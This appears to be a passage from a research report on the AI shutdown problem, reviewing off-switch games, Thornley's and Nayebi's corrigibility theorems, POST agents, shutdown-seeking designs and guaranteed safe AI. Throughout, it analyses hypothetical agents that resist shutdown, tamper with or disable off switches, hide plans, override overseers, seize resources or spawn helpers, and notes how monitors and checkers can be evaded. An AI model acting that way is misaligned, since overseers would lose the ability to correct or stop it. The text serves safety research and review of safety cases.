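Here π(*u*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *u*, so its slope π′ measures how closely her choices follow the action's value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The robot is sometimes right to ignore the human, and the paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers can't simply make the robot more uncertain, because that makes it worse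 at choosing useful actions, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

The off-switch game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a class of games in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows. In this broader class, the result can fail after small changes to the rules. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds instead of one and the robot can ignore orders. The human rejects the robot's first proposal and tells it to shut down, but the robot has a second idea, which it thinks is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round. Shutting down yields 0, whereas staying on and asking about the second idea yields an expected total of 4.5 over the nine remaining rounds, so the robot stays on.

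Another small change, letting the human also answer "wait", fixes this. The robot then infers from a shutdown order that it has no better idea to offer, and it complies. But in longer games the human has to judge more complicated plans and is likely to make more mistakes. Questions also take up her time. If that time were worth more than 4 in the original example, the robot would act without asking. Some of these failures are mild. In the ten-round game, the robot doesn't carry out the action that the human rejected, though it still disobeys a shutdown order.

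A robot may not always defer to a human, even a perfectly rational one, if the two know different things. Suppose a robot wants to restart a server. Half the time, the robot knows that the restart is safe and worth 10. The other half, the restart is worth 10 if nobody is using the server and −30 if a customer is. In either case, there is a 50% chance that a customer is using the server, and only the human can see this. The robot can't explain what it knows. If it always asks, a human who sees a customer expects the restart to be worth −10 on average, so she switches the robot off, which is worth 0. This policy averages 5. If the robot instead asks only when it doesn't know that the restart is safe, the average rises to 7.5, so both do better when the robot sometimes bypasses her.

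*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can happen in optimal play, with a robot that shares the human's goals. In the server example, a robot that could tell the human everything would have no reason to bypass her. But the paper also shows that a limited communication channel can make the robot defer less than it would with no channel. This matters for frontier models because an overseer rarely knows everything that a model has read or computed.

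Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their model: the robot can learn what the human wants only from her choice. If it had other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both how accurate the agent's confidence is and what else the agent can learn from. It conjectures that agents in practice usually treat their goals as settled, in which case the off-switch result would not apply to them, though it acknowledges rival views.

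The largest assumption is that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists this as the first premise of the approach. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such an agent is itself a difficult open problem. People want an off switch largely in case they have failed to give the agent the right goal, and the off-switch theorem doesn't cover that case.

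### Thornley's theorems

Soares and colleagues had shown that particular utility functions fail. Thornley asks which general features of an agent's preferences lead to interference, without assuming that it maximises expected utility. His agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and the probability of a press might then be 0.5, 0.1 or 0.9 respectively. Thornley proves that if the agent satisfies the first six conditions in the table, it will try to prevent a press whenever it prefers the prospect of staying on, and try to cause one whenever it prefers the prospect of shutting down.

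| Condition | What the agent does | Thornley's view of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Ranks two prospects the same way whatever else is on offer | Some promise, but Armstrong's indifferent agents drop it and have known faults |
| Backward Induction | Predicts its own next choice and plans accordingly | Hard to see how the agent could be useful |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Cares about what results, not about whether it tampered with the button | A natural candidate, but at most part of a solution |
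| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Doesn't mind when probability moves between prospects it ranks equally | Hard to see how this would help |
| Transitivity | Ranks A at least as high as C if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C | Hard to see how this would help |
| Better Chances | Prefers a higher probability of the prospect it likes better | Needed for minimally sensible action |
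| Completeness | Can rank any two prospects, if only as equal | The option he was exploring |

The proof, in outline, is that if an agent cares only about results, its three options are different mixtures of the same two prospects, staying on and shutting down. An agent that prefers one prospect picks the option that makes that prospect most likely.

This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference if its preferences are also complete. He imagines an agent that discovers facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to the short run with three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. With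 zero to five facts possible in each, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long run, and the agent must prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of them.

Thornley's third theorem shows that patient agents can find it worthwhile to tamper with the shutdown button even when this takes time and effort. Suppose that an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that it is equally happy to shut down at the second step or to spend that step finding nothing and then shut down. Then it will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown and find 101 facts later. More patient agents would give up more. People want agents that can work towards distant goals, and this requires the same patience that makes tampering worthwhile.

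Developers could instead train the agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, by giving it a lower reward whenever it blocks someone's access to it. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering that came up in training, and still be willing to mislead the programmers or build a decoy button. Or its aversion might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity after training.

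### Does asking the agent to stop change its preferences?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these theorems don't show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. He changes the problem by specifying the circumstances, above all those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also replaces the button with any kind of request, and he no longer requires that the agent never cause a shutdown request, because an agent on course for catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it.

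Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to do anything. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. A request could change an agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. It could also change the agent's choice if the agent cares about respecting people's wishes. Such an agent would not be indifferent between obeying a request and resisting it, so it would violate the condition about button manipulation.

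The argument from evidence works best for catastrophes. Suppose an agent is 90% sure its plan is good, and people misjudge such plans 20% of the time. After a request to stop, the agent should put the chance that the plan is bad at about 31%. If a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −10, it should still carry on, with an expected gain of about 3.8. If a bad plan is worth −100, it should stop. But this argument works only if the agent counts the catastrophe as a loss. Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one so unconcerned that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Predicting the second kind of agent requires a further argument, which Thornley's theorems don't provide.

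That is a fair demand to make of someone who argues from the theorems to existential risk. But a developer who proposes to resume training with shutdown as a safeguard has to show that the agent would care enough to comply, and a gap in the argument that agents will resist isn't evidence of that.

Thorstad's expanded model begins when a person may make a request, so it leaves out what the agent does beforehand. An agent that would obey if asked, but gets more of what it wants if nobody asks, has a reason to hide its plans. Thorstad still requires that agents not prevent requests, but his distinction between preferences before and after a request explains only why an agent would obey a request.

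He is right that an agent heading for catastrophe should be free to raise the alarm. In other cases, the requirement he drops still protects people from an agent that does damage to get itself switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being turned off, and acknowledges the related danger that the system might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

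Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces ideal behaviour in training. If a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two of its rewards gives another that fits the training equally well but favours staying on. If enough such swaps are available, most of the agents that training could produce avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers that learners apply what they have learned to new cases, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. His objection undermines the assumption of equal likelihood, but he accepts a milder worry that current training may include too few shutdown requests and too few situations with catastrophic stakes.

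### Which designs to distrust

Someone deciding whether to resume training can best use these results to check the shutdown claim in a safety case. If the developer relies on a reward for shutting down, the reviewer should ask how that reward stays in balance as the agent's prospects change, and who maintains the off switch, since an agent indifferent to shutdown won't. If the developer relies on the agent's uncertainty about human wishes, the reviewer needs to know how often the overseers are wrong, how confident the agent is, and what it can learn without them. The reviewer should be suspicious of penalties for tampering, because they leave the agent's motive to tamper in place. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

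Thornley offers the reviewer a more general test. He writes that we can be no more confident that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button than we are that it violates at least one of his conditions. A developer should therefore be able to say which condition its model violates and give evidence that it does. The developer should also give evidence that this violation keeps the model from interfering, because an agent can violate a condition, for example by having intransitive preferences, and still resist shutdown.

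None of this proves that shutdownable agents can't exist, because each theorem applies only to agents that meet its conditions. Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation, and Thornley hopes to find one by giving up completeness. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that its method satisfies every condition on the 2015 list except the one about building other agents, and that an extension deals with that one too.

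## What do the recent corrigibility proofs establish?

Most of the theorems described so far concern agents that would interfere with a shutdown button. Since 2025, several theorists have designed agents that they argue would provably leave it alone. Nayebi makes the boldest claim in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The paper, revised for a workshop in January 2026, now describes its result as the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". A developer with such a solution would have strong support for the shutdown claim in its safety case.

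### Five scores in place of one reward

Nayebi first concludes that no single reward function can meet all five conditions of the 2015 shutdown problem in every world of the following kind. An agent maximises a single reward, added up over time. It can switch itself off, after which it gets no reward, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the largest ordinary reward. The reward function also mistakenly gives positive rewards in some states that people would regard as catastrophic. The agent therefore gets more reward in a catastrophe than when switched off, and more still by tampering.

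The result counts against training a model on one task reward and trusting it to accept shutdown. It does not cover a system that has no means of tampering and whose reward function ranks catastrophes correctly, though a developer would have to show that its system meets both conditions.

Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five separate scores, which he calls utility heads, and to weight the safety scores so heavily that the task score can never outweigh them. The illustrative weights below meet his conditions if the task score runs from −10 to 10 and an irreversible step lowers the low-impact score by at least 0.5.

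| Score | How the agent earns or loses it | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Gains by waiting for approval; loses by acting without it or switching itself off | −1 to 1 | 100 |
| Switch access | Loses by changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 70 |
| Truthfulness | Gains if all its messages are true; loses otherwise | −1 or 1 | 60 |
| Low impact | Loses by changing how well a range of other goals could be met, compared with doing nothing | −1 to 0 | 50 |
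| Task | Gains by being useful | −10 to 10 | 1 |

The weighted scores still add up to one number, which looks like the kind of reward Nayebi has just ruled out. He answers that the gaps between the weights make the safety scores dominate. What the scores reward therefore matters more than how many there are.

### One round

Theorem 1 covers a single round of the off-switch game in which the human and the agent may each know things that the other doesn't. The agent can wait for approval, disable the switch and act, or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that if the weights are far enough apart, the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid side effects. The agent pursues its task only after meeting these requirements.

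Under the example weights, the agent gains 200 points for deference by waiting instead of acting. By acting, it could gain at most 190: 120 for truthfulness, 50 for low impact and 20 for the task. Disabling the switch can only lower its score for switch access. So the agent waits, whatever it believes about the action.

This improves on the original off-switch game, where the robot defers only while the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Nayebi's agent defers to a human who makes mistakes, even when it has information that she lacks. But in the server example, it would ask every time and so do worse on average than the robot that sometimes bypasses the human.

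However, the proof assumes much of what it concludes. The agent waits because its designer set the reward for waiting higher than anything else could earn it. The theorem shows that the five scores can work together without one defeating another, which Soares and colleagues could not show for their own candidates. It doesn't show how to build an agent that maximises them. It also doesn't prove that an agent shuts down once the human has pressed the switch, because the rules of the game already ensure this if the switch works.

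Theorem 2 allows for imperfect learning. With the example weights, the chance that the agent breaks a safety rule in one round is at most 0.32 times the sum of the planning error and four times the error in the learned score. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 1.6%. But the total score has a range of 460 points, so an error of 0.01 is about one part in 46,000. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error over every possible history. A network can be very accurate on average and still be badly wrong in rare situations.

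### Many rounds

Frontier training and deployment involve long sequences of actions. Over many rounds, an agent that earns points by waiting for approval again has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would stop earning those points. Suppose the human will press the switch if the agent asks her now, but wouldn't press it in later rounds. Disabling the switch loses the agent at most 460 points this round, but lets it earn another 100 points for deference in every later round. If it values each round at 0.9 of the one before, those later points are worth 900 in a long game, so it disables the switch to keep earning them.

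Theorem 3, which covers many rounds, excludes this case by assuming a very impatient agent. Let *γ* be the value that the agent places on the next round relative to the present one, and let *M* be the largest total that the five scores can reach in size, which is 290 in the example. Each of three safety margins, the amounts by which the safety scores outweigh the rest, must exceed

2*Mγ*/(1 − *γ*).

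One of the margins is at most the weight on low impact, and Nayebi's other conditions make *M* more than 4.5 times that weight. Therefore 9*γ*/(1 − *γ*) < 1, so *γ* must be below 0.1, or below 0.009 with the example weights. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) suggests enlarging the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but larger weights also increase *M*, so no choice of weights can raise the limit above 0.1.

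An agent with a *γ* of 0.1 values a reward two rounds away at 1% of an immediate one. Theorem 3 therefore does not cover the patient agents that, according to Thornley's third theorem, have the strongest reasons to tamper with their buttons.

Even for impatient agents, the guarantees weaken quickly:

- **Breaking a safety rule:** the bound multiplies the combined error by 1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² and so on, with one term for each round. At *γ* = 0.1, ten rounds give a factor of more than 1.1 billion.
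- **Losing control gradually:** Nayebi represents this with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. For ten rounds, the theorem says that the chance of the meter passing 0.9 is at most 96%, provided the agent breaks no rule.
- **Benefiting the human:** the guarantee requires the agent's average usefulness to be at least the maximum possible usefulness in every permitted situation. It can't exceed the maximum, and if it equals the maximum, the formula allows no error at all.

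The theorem also assumes that any agent the original creates inherits the same five scores, so it meets by definition the 2015 condition about building other agents. A developer would still have to make sure that the scores were copied.

The word "complete" is too strong. The design addresses all five conditions of the shutdown problem, and in one round it meets the four that apply there. But Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken safety measure or at least report it. Nayebi's switch-access score penalises any change in whether the switch works, even an improvement. If a wire is fraying, the agent loses points by repairing it, because the switch would have failed if the agent had done nothing.

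The first version of the paper called the framework "implementable" and suggested a way to measure each score in a language model. For example, deference could be estimated from the probability that the model assigns to a stop signal, and truthfulness from a check against retrieved documents. The 2026 abstract drops the word "implementable", and Nayebi now writes that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Someone deciding on a restart could take a sensible design principle from the paper, which is to keep obedience separate from the task reward and give it priority. But the proof would add little to the case for restarting a long run with a patient agent.

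### Can anyone check the finished agent?

Nayebi also asks what happens if an attacker changes the agent's values. He proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that does nothing while *P* runs and misbehaves if *P* stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore be used to solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

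The theorem rules out a universal checker that a regulator could apply to anything a company submitted, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is uncheckable. People can prove that many individual programs stop, and a developer could likewise choose a design simple enough to verify.

Nayebi offers a way around it for short periods. He states that a checker restricted to a limited number of steps can determine in a reasonable time whether the chance of a violation is zero. It can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince an inspector that the agent is safe without disclosing the network's weights. That would appeal to treaty parties that distrust one another.

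Taken literally, though, the statement is too strong. An agent could guess a random solution to a hard logic puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast and reliable checker could also tell whether such puzzles have solutions, and computer scientists believe no fast method can do that. A check based on samples can realistically find only fairly common behaviour. Ten thousand test runs would miss a one-in-a-million violation about 99% of the time. The tests envisaged in the first version of the paper run to thousands of tokens, whereas a training run continues for far longer.

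### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, takes up the option that his earlier theorems left open and abandons completeness. He last revised the paper in July 2026. His proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if

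1. it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent that discovers facts would always pick a long run with three facts over a long run with two. It would pick at random between either of these and a short run with three facts. Increasing the number of facts in the long run to a thousand wouldn't change that, so, unlike Armstrong's compensation, the agent's lack of preference doesn't depend on a precise balance of rewards.

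Real choices involve uncertainty about when shutdown will come. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+: the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different run lengths. An ordinary agent ranks an action *a* by

Σ P(*ℓ* | *a*) E[*u* | *ℓ*, *a*],

where *ℓ* is the length of the run, *u* is the utility, and the sum covers all lengths. An agent with Neutrality+ acts as if it could not affect the probabilities. One can represent it by replacing P(*ℓ* | *a*) with a fixed weight *w*(*ℓ*) that is the same for every action.

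Here is a sketch of how POST leads to that result. Suppose blocking the button makes long runs more likely than leaving it alone would, but lowers expected utility at every length. The agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, so a natural extra condition is that it will give up no utility to shift probability from short runs to long ones. It does have preferences between runs of the same length, and blocking the button makes things worse at every length. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the button alone and no reason to block it. If an action raises utility at some lengths and lowers it at others, the usual assumptions behind expected utility determine how much weight each length gets.

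In the following example a run is either short or long, and the agent with Neutrality+ gives the two lengths equal weight.

| Action | Chance of a short run | Utility if short | Utility if long | Ordinary agent's value | Neutrality+ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Block it | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Cause a press | 0.9 | 3 | 9 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Block it by seizing a faster server | 0.1 | 5 | 11 | 10.4 | 8 |

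Blocking the button leaves the agent worse off by 1 at either length. The ordinary agent accepts this loss to make early shutdown less likely, but the agent with Neutrality+ refuses. It would refuse with any weights and for any loss above zero, because blocking leaves it worse off however long it runs. For the same reason, it won't accept a loss to get the button pressed. These choices don't depend on whether the agent has good goals. Thornley's example is an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

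In the last row, the agent blocks the button by moving to a server that also speeds up its work. It gains at both lengths, so it goes ahead. Neutrality+ removes only the motive to resist shutdown for the sake of a longer run. It leaves every other motive in place, including the motive to build helpers that continue the work after the agent stops. A developer relying on POST would have to show that resistance always has a downside for the agent, or add a safeguard for cases where the agent benefits from resisting.

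The agent must also believe that every action leaves some chance of every run length. If it thought that blocking the button would make early shutdown impossible, blocking and not blocking would no longer offer the same possible run lengths. It would then choose between them at random, and might block the button. Thornley thinks this worry is easy to answer, and few real actions do make shutdown literally impossible.

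Another objection is that POST might not last. An agent with no preference between runs of different lengths might swap a long run with three facts for a short run, then swap that for a long run with two facts, which is worse than what it started with. An agent that noticed this might complete its own preferences to protect itself, and it would then no longer satisfy POST. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, refusing any series of trades that leaves it worse off. Some philosophers consider such resolve irrational, but a designer only needs to know that an agent can have it. Training would have to instil this disposition as well.

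### Training towards POST

Thornley argues that POST should be easier to instil than good values or a dislike of resisting shutdown, because it is a simple condition that doesn't depend on what people want. The training method gives the agent a lower reward each time it repeats a run length, and hides from it which lengths it chose before. Suppose the reward starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier choice of the same length. An agent that chooses the long run four times in a row earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. One that tosses a fair coin each time averages about 3.71. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't deliberately alternate between lengths, so choosing at random is the best it can do. Within a run of either length, it still earns more by doing the task well.

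In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) used the method to train simple reinforcement learning agents, and Thornley reports that it worked well in that setting. This shows that training can produce the random choices that define POST. It is weaker evidence about agents that understand what shutdown is and have many ways to avoid it.

Because Thornley defines POST by behaviour, testers can look for it directly. They can repeatedly offer a model the same choice between a short and a long run and record how often it picks each. If it picks the long run 999 times in 1,000, it is choosing almost as an agent with a preference would. Testers would need a wide variety of such choices, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation.

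Thorstad objects that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", a reduction in the model's performance. POST could plausibly do this. Thornley compares his agents to a person who is certain that nothing she does affects her chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would have little reason to look before crossing a road, and a delivery robot with the same outlook might not use battery power to avoid a collision. The designer could reduce the loss by counting only deliberate shutdowns as the end of a run, but would then have to teach the robot to distinguish them from accidental ones.

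### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes an agent whose main goal is to shut down, the opposite of neutrality. To get useful work from it, the developer puts it in two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a shutdown button just outside it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. A system with modest abilities can't leave the inner sandbox, so it turns to its second goal, the task. A system with dangerous abilities gets out and presses the button. For instance, the developer might set up a public web page that triggers shutdown when the system visits it, so a model that gained unrestricted internet access could switch itself off.

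The paper gives an informal theorem, which describes an AI system by a list of its capabilities. For every dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level at which four things hold:

- Any system at or above the lower level can break out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between the two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That system breaks out at once and presses the button.
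- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

It follows that nobody ever builds the dangerous system. The proof takes a few lines and, as the paper acknowledges, depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Its purpose is to make those assumptions explicit, and they are useful to someone planning a restart. The second assumption supports raising a cap on computing power in small steps, because a large jump in capability could skip the warning. The third assumption could fail if, for example, earlier training had taught the system to finish every task it receives, so that it delayed its shutdown until the work was done.

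The last assumption matters most for a resumption decision because it requires people to halt and stay halted. They can't use the theorem to decide when to resume, since resuming with a stronger system would violate that assumption. The paper accepts that developers might reasonably continue after studying what happened and learning something that reassures them, but the safety valve is pointless if they simply strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

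*Corrigibility Transformation*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier for its claims to meet the 2015 conditions, aims to convert an existing goal into one that accepts correction. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent changes to its goal without any loss. It then receives that predicted amount even if it accepts a change, so it gains nothing by resisting. This resembles Armstrong's compensation, and a reviewer should check whether it also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the off switch working.

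### Several corrigible agents together

All of these designs concern a single agent, but a group of agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether agents that would each defer to a human when alone still do so together. It uses the original kind of off-switch agent.

They first find exactly when one such agent defers. Suppose its belief about the value of an action is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and *β* measures how error-prone the human is. The agent defers if and only if

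|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

When *σ* and *β* are both 1, it defers as long as *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In a hypothetical case, two agents each control an advertising campaign under the same marketing manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, so each would defer if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their combined value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table gives each agent's expected value, with the first agent's figure first.

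| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First agent switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, the first agent can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Once it acts, the second agent can raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. If neither agent randomises, the only stable outcome is that both override the manager. An agent that waited would risk the manager running only the other campaign. When both act, each has a lower expected value than if both had waited, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

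Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference carries over to groups when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. A small departure from this condition can end deference. If an agent values its action at 0.4 and expects a bonus of 0.15 when both act, the action's contribution rises to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, and the agent stops deferring. In real projects, actions usually help or hinder one another, so exact addition would be unusual. The model could also make the problem look worse than it is, because its agents choose at the same moment and can't communicate. If they could talk, they might agree to wait.

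The result doesn't transfer automatically to the newer designs. In a single round, Nayebi's agent earns its points for waiting regardless of what other agents do, so it would still wait. POST agents have a different weakness in groups. Neutrality+ makes agent A neutral about its own shutdown, but it doesn't cover the shutdown of agent B, which leaves the length of A's run unchanged. If B's work raises A's utility at every run length, A has an ordinary reason to keep B running. Two POST agents might therefore protect each other, although neither would protect itself. A safety case built on any of these theorems needs to cover the whole group of agents in a run.

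### Who holds the switch?

The off-switch game has one human, whom the agent is meant to serve. Nayebi proves that even in this setting, corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can meet the corrigibility conditions and still do harm on average, or do good while violating them. To guarantee a benefit in one round, he assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever she expects its action to be worse for her than shutdown. People outside the game have no say, and their interests don't count.

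*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* acknowledges that its method does not settle how society would fare under a controlled AI, or how much that depends on who controls it. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that corrigibility increases some dangers. The first person to gain access to a corrigible superintelligence could use it to take over the world, and if many people had access, some would use it to do enormous harm. Fixing the system's values in advance would avoid these dangers, but then people could not correct a moral mistake. The essay prefers a pause to either option.

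One reply to the essay argues that corrigibility would not last long, because a system that has to check with its owner would lose to a rival that doesn't. The owner would soon replace it with an unrestricted system that shared her values, leaving a political struggle over whose values the system serves. The essay's author largely accepts this, but sees almost no chance that good people would win such a struggle.

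Under a treaty, a vote on resuming training could depend on who gives the system its orders, a question that may seem settled when a company restarts its own training, since its staff do. A government might accept a corrigibility proof and oppose a rival's restart more strongly because of it, since the proof implies that the rival's system would reliably do what the rival wanted. The parties could respond by requiring several governments to approve dangerous actions, or by giving each of them a shutdown key. However, the theorems above don't cover agents that answer to several overseers with conflicting aims, and Agrawal and colleagues expect such cases to be harder than the ones they solved.

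## Could guaranteed safe AI justify resuming?

The corrigibility proofs apply only to agents with particular preferences, and it is hard to tell whether a trained network has them. Guaranteed safe AI avoids this difficulty. Whatever the agent's preferences, a separate program checks its outputs against a mathematical description of the world before they take effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined this family of designs. If such a check worked for a frontier model, a decision-maker could resume training without trusting the model.

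### World model, specification and verifier

The design adds three parts to the AI system: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Given a state of the world and an action the AI could take, the world model returns a probability distribution over what happens next, or a set of distributions if the designers don't know which is right. The safety specification gives each policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) a number between 0 and 1 under each world model, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier calculates this number or finds bounds on it.

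The verifier computes limits on *ψ*(*π*, *m*), where *π* is the policy, *m* the world model and *ψ* the specification. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public set that range through deliberation. Because the formula uses *m* rather than the world itself, the guarantee is only as good as the world model. They therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where it can't be exact.

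They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks interpret some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
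| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Most current testing of AI models falls in the lower half of the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this testing insufficient because testers can miss serious faults. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can report how much it has left to search.

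The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification or a reliable upper bound on the chance that it doesn't. The definition also allows an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computing time. Such an estimate would be awkward for a resumption decision, because the people deciding need a figure by a certain date and couldn't tell how far the estimate still was from the bound.

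In the earlier notation, the verifier supplies *e*, the risk of a restart if the assumptions hold. The chance of an error in the world model is part of *q*, the chance that the assumptions don't hold. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee includes some of *q*. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. A property proved over *n* steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

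### Is proof the only path?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the much stronger claim that proof is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling. Both also helped write the 2024 paper, which presents guaranteed safe AI as one of several complementary lines of research and accepts that there may be other ways to get a quantitative guarantee.

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan covers machinery as well as AI. Chips would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with a specification, and drones and DNA synthesisers would have similar locks. A terrorist group that wanted to use AI to spread a virus would fail at every stage, because the design software, the data centre, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety. They also expect that powerful deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which they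 consider too messy to verify. Developers would train a network to discover a method, then use AI tools to turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that only provable safety will do. Under the theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find. This is correct for a property of a finite computer, because if the property holds, a list of everything the computer could do would count as a proof. But the list may be far too long to write, since even a 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

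The inference is weaker for claims about the outside world. If such a claim has no proof, it is false in some world that fits the axioms, but that world may not be ours. The axioms may leave out the fact that makes the system safe. A missing proof is therefore a reason for caution, but Tegmark and Omohundro go too far in treating it as evidence of a real flaw.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative safety bound, as it is illegal to sell drugs without one. Like PauseAI's demand for provable safety, this would require a guarantee before development goes ahead.

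### A worked example: steadying an electricity grid

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds research on guarantees for systems such as power grids. In *Safeguarded AI*, the agency's programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann warns that finding an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be intractable. She suggests using certificates instead, which are compact mathematical objects whose existence implies the desired property and which are much easier to check than to find.

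Suppose a battery keeps a grid's frequency close to 50 hertz, and let *x* be the deviation from 50. Every second, a small neural network reads *x* and sets the battery's correction, *u*(*x*), while changes in supply and demand shift the frequency by a further amount *d*. The figures here are invented.

- **World model:** the next deviation is *x* + *u*(*x*) + *d*, and *d* is always between −0.1 and 0.1.
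- **Safety specification:** the deviation never exceeds 0.5 in either direction.
- **Certificate:** the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, together with a proof that *x* + *u*(*x*) is between −0.4 and 0.4 for every *x* in the interval.

If the deviation starts inside the interval, the correction brings it to within 0.4 of zero and the disturbance adds at most 0.1, so the deviation is still inside the interval a second later. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so it never leaves. Checking the proof doesn't require understanding how the network works. The verifier can, for instance, cut the interval into small pieces and bound the network's output on each.

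Every step of this argument relies on something that could be false of the real grid.

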